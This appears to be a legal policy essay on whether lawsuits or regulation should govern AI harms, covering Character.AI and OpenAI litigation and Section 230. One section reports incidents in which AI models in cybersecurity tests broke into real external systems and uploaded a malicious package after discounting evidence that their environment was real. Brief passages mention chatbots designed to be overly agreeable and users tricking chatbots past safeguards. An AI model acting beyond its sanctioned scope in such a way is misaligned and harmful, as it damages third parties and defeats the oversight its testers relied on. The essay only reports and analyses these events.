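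Thierer would presumably suggest insurance. But the firm with $1 billion has no reason to buy $10 billion of cover, since a fair premium would be $100 million and its own expected loss is only $10 million. The government could require it to buy the cover, which would give insurers good reason to inspect its work. This requirement would be an ex ante rule, though R Street might object to it less than to a licence.

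### The chatbot cases

The most important early test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with Google, which had close ties to it. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A trial was due in November 2026, but the parties settled that January. CJR notes that Character.AI admitted no liability and that no judge made a final ruling on its free-speech defence.

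Thierer and Dickinson can take some encouragement from Garcia's case. Her lawyers used old law to get claims about a new kind of product past a motion to dismiss, and the case settled only about 15 months after the complaint. In October 2025, while it was pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its bots. Politicians and regulators were also pressing the company by then, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuit alone.

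The settlement is more awkward for Dickinson's theory. He wants the law to develop as judicial decisions accumulate, but defendants can slow this down by settling the cases most likely to produce those decisions. The next bereaved family can cite the 2025 ruling, but a preliminary decision by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

Character.AI later became a real example of a developer with limited means. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. Lawsuits were only part of the problem. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and the Law360 article also mentions high development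 costs.

The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can usually leave the company's old debts behind. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, cites a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy for this reason. Dent (2026) reports in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that the company agreed in early December to sell what remained to a little-known buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. People with unpaid claims against Character.AI will have to compete with its other creditors for the proceeds, unless they can also sue a richer company, as Garcia did.

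*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, uses the bankruptcy to argue for a federal duty of care towards children. Developers would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. The duty of care is close to ordinary negligence law, and Congress would mainly be settling whether it applies to chatbots. Compulsory testing departs further from R Street's position, and is also the part that could still do some good when a developer has little money left.

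### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have more money than most families, and they can sue on behalf of the public. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so support for suing AI companies extends beyond the left.

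Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that it misled consumers about safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replies that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections.

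This approach avoids some of the difficulty over causation, because a state does not usually have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that OpenAI deceived consumers. The suits also rely on the general statutes that Thierer and Dickinson recommend, so they are a good test of that position. None had produced a judgment by early December 2026. The closest guide to how long they may take is the litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety by the time the eight states filed. That is a large sum even for Meta, but the settlement took about three years to reach, and an AI company might release several generations of models in that time.

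OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida sued. In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated the new version an "unacceptable risk", saying that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Given the timing, Florida's lawsuit may have led OpenAI to act sooner, but the company was also facing dozens of private suits.

Some of the states' demands go well beyond compensation. Xinhua reports that they would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, a state court would be imposing a precautionary rule on AI research, with less technical help than an agency would have. Thierer's preference for courts over regulators assumes that courts will mostly stick to compensating people for past harm. Litigation may also lead to the legislation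 it was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an AEI commentary, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to show lawmakers which chatbot features they might ban.

### Who pays when an AI agent breaks into a company?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions by their own models.

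A company that suffered such an intrusion would most naturally sue the developer for negligence. Carelessness should be fairly easy to show, because anyone who tests a hacking tool should check that it cannot reach the internet. The bigger obstacle is that many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a break-in may well count as one.

The other claims fit less well:

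- **Product liability** generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product. A model in an internal test may not have reached the market.
- **Contract** helps only if the victim happened to be the developer's customer, and then only if the terms cover the loss.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act**, the main federal anti-hacking statute, allows some civil suits but requires intentional access without permission. The testers meant to attack a simulation, and it is unclear whose intention counts when a model picks a real target.

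People who downloaded the malicious package and customers whose data a model exposed might also sue, but each might have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If an outside contractor had set up the test, the developer could try to recover some of the cost from the contractor. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Anthropic published its findings, but a developer that fears large damages has a reason to keep such findings private.

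Several senators from both parties have since called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the state suits against OpenAI also complain of such agents. A clear right to sue would help companies whose losses are only financial. Criminal penalties could deter executives whose firm is too poor to pay damages, though prosecutors would normally have to prove a guilty state of mind, and an honest configuration mistake might not meet that standard. Holding developers liable for everything a user does would be much harsher, especially for those who release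 their models for anyone to download.

The proposal relies on penalties after harm, which Thierer prefers to licensing. But it would also be a new AI-specific law, and it implies that the senators don't think existing law is clear enough.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that liability is necessary but insufficient. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies, arguing that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Marcus answered that existing laws predate AI and leave gaps, and that litigation "can take a decade or more". When Hawley asked whether he really thought litigation was slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did, but Hawley insisted that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

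Marcus (2026) returned to the exchange that September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, after the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks had promoted liability as an alternative to regulation. He points out that commercial aviation has and needs both, and quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who observes that cars, drugs and financial services combine liability with government standards, verification and incident reporting. Hawley now supports regulation as well as lawsuits.

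Shavell would largely agree with Marcus, since he concluded that liability and regulation should generally be used together, in proportions that depend on the risk. Marcus goes too far when he writes that without the right regulation "liability is pointless", because Garcia obtained a settlement without any new AI regulation. He also overestimated how long a case like hers would take. But a fast lawsuit doesn't help if the firm cannot pay or if nobody can trace the harm to its source.

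The charge of a false dichotomy applies more to Lonsdale than to Thierer, who counts existing regulators as part of his system. But it is a serious problem for Thierer on frontier models, because no agency on his list reviews them before release, so his system has to rely mainly on liability.

R Street's best reply is that regulation can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a medical device with full FDA approval was immune from many state-law claims about its safety. If Congress created a weak licensing scheme for AI, developers would lobby for the same protection, and victims could end up with a weak regulator and no way to sue. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that approval is no defence, but the companies with most at stake would have a say in how that clause was drafted. This is a good argument against licensing,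 but it has little force against the incident reporting on Kornbluh's list, because filing a report does not amount to government approval and the reports could give plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise struggle to get.

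## Should Section 230 protect generative AI from lawsuits?

R Street wants lawsuits to discipline AI developers, but it also wants Section 230 to protect developers from some lawsuits. Section 230 is a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. It is much less clear who is responsible when ChatGPT writes the lie.

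### What the statute covers

In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli traces the law to two conflicting court decisions about early online services. One court declined to hold CompuServe liable for defamatory content. Another treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, which gave companies a reason not to moderate.

Congress responded with a rule that nobody who runs or uses an "interactive computer service" can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that helped create a post can therefore lose its protection even if a user created most of it.

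Almost every website helps "develop" its users' posts in some trivial way, so courts ask whether the company *materially contributed* to what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 case, Roommates.com required users to answer discriminatory questions about whom they would live with. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site from liability for those answers but did protect it for what users wrote in an open-ended comment box.

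Software that handles all content the same way usually counts as a neutral tool. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued Google over a search snippet that falsely suggested he had committed a crime. Google won because its software had only rearranged existing text.

### The bill to remove the protection

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 1993*, 2023). The bill would have removed Section 230 protection whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. Companies would have kept only the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. The bill would not have created an agency, a licence or a new ground for suing.

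Hawley tried to pass the bill that December without a committee vote, which works only if no senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* recounts, and it expired at the end of that Congress.

Several successors followed:

- The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product-liability claims under federal law, according to Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.
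- Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act* describes a House bill of December 2025 that would exclude AI-generated content from Section 230.
- The Sunset Section 230 Act would repeal the whole section two years after enactment. Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) lists ten sponsors from both parties.
- A House Democrat released a draft in October 2026 to make suing AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

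None of these bills appears to have become law. Medill News Service reported that when Blumenthal, one of the sunset bill's sponsors, was asked about its chances in committee, he said he would like to see the Kids Online Safety Act reach the floor.

### R Street's case for protection

In December 2023, Thierer and his colleague Shoshana Weissmann attacked S. 1993 in R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. They argued that ChatGPT forms its answers from other people's text, much as Google forms its search snippets, so Section 230 may well cover both.

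The comparison suits an AI search tool that closely summarises a newspaper article, but it is much weaker when a chatbot makes something up. A snippet takes its words from a web page, whereas a language model composes new sentences. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the defence should fail if the falsehood did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people build all their sentences from words they have met before, which doesn't excuse them from libel.

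R Street Institute (2023) also signed a letter to Senate leaders with the American Civil Liberties Union and eight other organisations. The letter is more cautious about existing law. It concedes that Section 230's supporters disagree about AI output, and that the law's own authors think AI companies help create it. (Those authors are Chris Cox and Ron Wyden. Thierer recalled in FIRE's *So to Speak Podcast Transcript* that he worked closely with their offices in the 1990s.)

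The letter's main objection is that S. 1993 was far too broad. Its definition of generative AI could have included autocomplete, and a website that used GPT-4 to moderate posts might have lost protection for posts that people wrote themselves. The bill also withdrew protection from companies but not from users. Someone who tricked ChatGPT into writing a libel and then reposted it might have been immune while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. These objections to S. 1993 are convincing, but a bill limited to words that a company's own model wrote would avoid most of them.

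Thierer worries most about small and open-source developers, who "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate", as he put it in R Street Institute's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*. Section 230 is valuable to a small company because a judge can dismiss a case before the company has spent much on lawyers. The Ninth Circuit once described the alternative as "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The law is less certain to help open-source developers, because it protects those who provide or use an online service, and a person who only publishes a model for others to download may not be doing either.

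R Street also credits Section 230 with building the American internet economy. Thierer and Weissmann point out that the digital economy provided 8 million jobs and 10.3 per cent of GDP in 2021. But those figures include computer hardware and telecommunications, and they don't measure how much of the growth came from Section 230. Doubt about whether the law covers AI hasn't kept large investors away, though small developers may have found money harder to raise. R Street itself has cited a projection of trillions of dollars in spending on AI infrastructure.

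### Two versions of the Tony Danza example

Thierer and Weissmann give the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to create a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. ChatGPT refused, but they suppose it had replied that Danza is known for hating puppies. They argue that S. 1993 would make OpenAI liable too, even though it was the user who intended the libel.

The bill would only have removed a defence. Danza would still have to prove libel, and a user who had asked for a lie would be unlikely to believe it. If the user posted the lie as fact, the user would be the obvious person to sue. Whether OpenAI should be immune is a harder question, because the user asked for a lie but the model generated the specific claim.

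Their other prompt is more favourable to OpenAI. They told ChatGPT to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. ChatGPT suggested an allergy and labelled the story as fiction. A user who removed the label and published the rest would have supplied both the damaging premise and the deception.

Now suppose that a user asks for a short biography of Danza, and the model adds that he hates puppies. R Street's argument about blaming the wrongdoer no longer helps, because the user has done nothing wrong. Neither the user nor any website supplied the claim, so it is hard to identify the other "information content provider" that the statute requires. If OpenAI were immune anyway, Danza might have nobody to sue.

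In a similar case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge held that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and how quickly the journalist realised it was wrong.

Cistulli notes that *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won, was not about Section 230, so a developer can win without immunity. This undercuts the R Street commentary's claim that AI companies "could not operate at all" under S. 1993. But Cistulli adds that OpenAI could afford an extensive defence, unlike most young companies. A victim whose employer believed the chatbot would also have a better case than Walters did.

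Other torts also have limits. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Whose words are they?

Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, argued for the opposite reading of the statute before the Senate Commerce Committee in March. Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that a company chooses its model's training data, fine-tunes the model and decides how it runs, so the output is substantially the company's own and does not come from "another". Carson would still protect a website that only hosts what its users made with AI tools.

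American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* sets out the reply that a developer supplies only the machinery, while other people supply the training data and the prompt. That argument is plausible when a user dictates a paragraph and asks the model to correct the spelling, but Carson's reading fits the invented biography much better.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm alert, still treats the status of generative AI products as a new question. It describes *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 ruling that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. That same year, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

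The closest ruling on AI-written text is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Victims of an investment scam alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to produce their advertisements, and a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge reasoned that if scammers asked for an advertisement promising enormous returns and the tool added a sales pitch about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck", that language would be Meta's. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for "a harmful lie" did not write the lie about puppies that the AI produced.

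Lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that this matters because a company that merely helped someone else advertise falsely is liable only if it knew about it, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable without knowing. They also stress that the judge had to assume the victims' allegations were true, and that other courts need not follow the decision. On the same day, the same court protected Meta in a case where its tools had only increased engagement with other people's advertisements.

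### Suing over design

Plaintiffs have also found a way past Section 230 by suing over a platform's design, regardless of who wrote the content. A young woman known as K.G.M., who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, alleged that infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations had addicted her and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

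Her lawyers argued that the apps would have harmed her no matter what she watched, so they were not asking the court to treat Meta or Google as the publisher of any particular video. They had a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Snap could have removed that filter without moderating anything its users posted.

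Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since people wouldn't scroll for hours without content to see. But the trial judge denied a new trial in June, reasoning that the verdict rested on design features.

In *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, Batt (2026) expects the verdict to help people who sue over chatbots. Batt works for Tech Justice Law, which has brought several such cases. She argues that chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than social media companies because a chatbot generates its own text.

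Most later rulings have gone the same way. In August a New Mexico judge held that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms or engagement features. That month the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that companies will now face long and costly cases, which is the burden R Street fears for small developers. But in September a federal judge used Section 230 to dismiss a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

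### The First Amendment as a second defence

Even without Section 230, the First Amendment limits what courts can punish. For example, a public figure who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about other people's posts as protected speech when those choices reflect the platform's own standards. It did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave.

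Zhao's *TikTok After Moody* explains that state judges have used that gap to let lawsuits against TikTok proceed. Some have also reasoned that endless scrolling can do harm regardless of content, and that the First Amendment does not protect a company that knowingly misleads its customers. None of these grounds fits an ordinary libel claim against a chatbot, which is plainly about content. There is little law on chatbots themselves. The judge in *Garcia* declined to treat their output as protected speech, but only at an early stage of the case.

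R Street's position on the First Amendment is in tension with its position on Section 230. In 2023 it argued that a chatbot's answers derive from other people's information. *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, which R Street published in August 2026, argues that most AI development is editorial decision-making that the First Amendment protects. A social media company can make both arguments about its feed because it selects posts that other people wrote, but an AI company would find it much harder to make both about a sentence its model composed. In a second alert, Crowell & Moring warns that companies whose AI features produce new content could end up with neither protection.

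### Can R Street rely on courts and ask for immunity?

On the Senate floor in 2023, Hawley reminded Cruz that Cruz had favoured letting people sue social media companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz answered that AI was too important to unleash trial lawyers on the whole industry. The same argument could be used to excuse almost any immunity for almost any promising industry.

R Street can give a better answer by separating speech from other harms. Section 230 would not block a lawsuit by a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Even for chatbots, the August 2026 commentary accepts that a company may be liable if it knowingly uses ineffective age checks, lies about safety or fails to activate crisis tools it promised. It calls for judges to be far more cautious when a plaintiff objects to lawful words, because developers might respond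 by making their models refuse sensitive subjects. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide, for example, could fail the people who most need to talk about it.

This position is coherent, but chatbots make it hard to separate design from content. The states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable. Agreeableness results from training, which is a design decision, but it appears only in what ChatGPT writes. A court would have to read a chatbot's conversations to judge whether the chatbot is dangerously agreeable, whereas it could consider infinite scrolling without reading any posts.

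R Street Institute is right that almost everything a model produces reflects some design choice, so plaintiffs could turn any complaint about speech into a product claim by calling it a design flaw. But if a claim failed whenever the harm came through words, a company whose careless training led a chatbot to encourage self-harm would also escape liability. One workable way to separate these cases is to distinguish a single objectionable answer from a dangerous tendency that the developer could have measured and reduced before release.

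R Street's proposed limits on design claims would require plaintiffs to identify a particular design decision, show that the company could have foreseen the danger and taken a sensible precaution, and prove that its failure to do so caused the injury. Courts would also consider whether the user deliberately defeated the safeguards. Jess Miers, who has argued that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT, likewise told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. These rules would address the case of a user who tricks a chatbot into libelling Tony Danza. They are largely ordinary negligence law, which courts can apply without granting immunity.

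The conflict is most serious for frontier models, where Thierer has to rely mainly on liability and some of the worst potential harms would come from text the models write. If a model explained to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, and the explanation counted as somebody else's information, Section 230 could block the victims' claims against the developer. No regulator would have checked the model beforehand.

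Carson's testimony also shows how the argument for the common law can be used against R Street. He describes a view that judges could have worked out sensible rules for online platforms case by case, but Section 230 stopped them from trying. Thierer and Dickinson give much the same reason for leaving AI to the courts. R Street could reply that the Prodigy decision had already set a harmful precedent by 1996. But no court has set an equivalent precedent for chatbots so far, and OpenAI won the Walters case under ordinary libel law.

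Lawsuits can be expensive even for companies that win them, which remains a fair concern, especially for small companies. Many states have a narrower remedy than immunity. Their anti-SLAPP laws let defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech and often recover their legal fees. Federal courts do not always apply these laws, but Congress could fix that without making developers immune from stronger claims.
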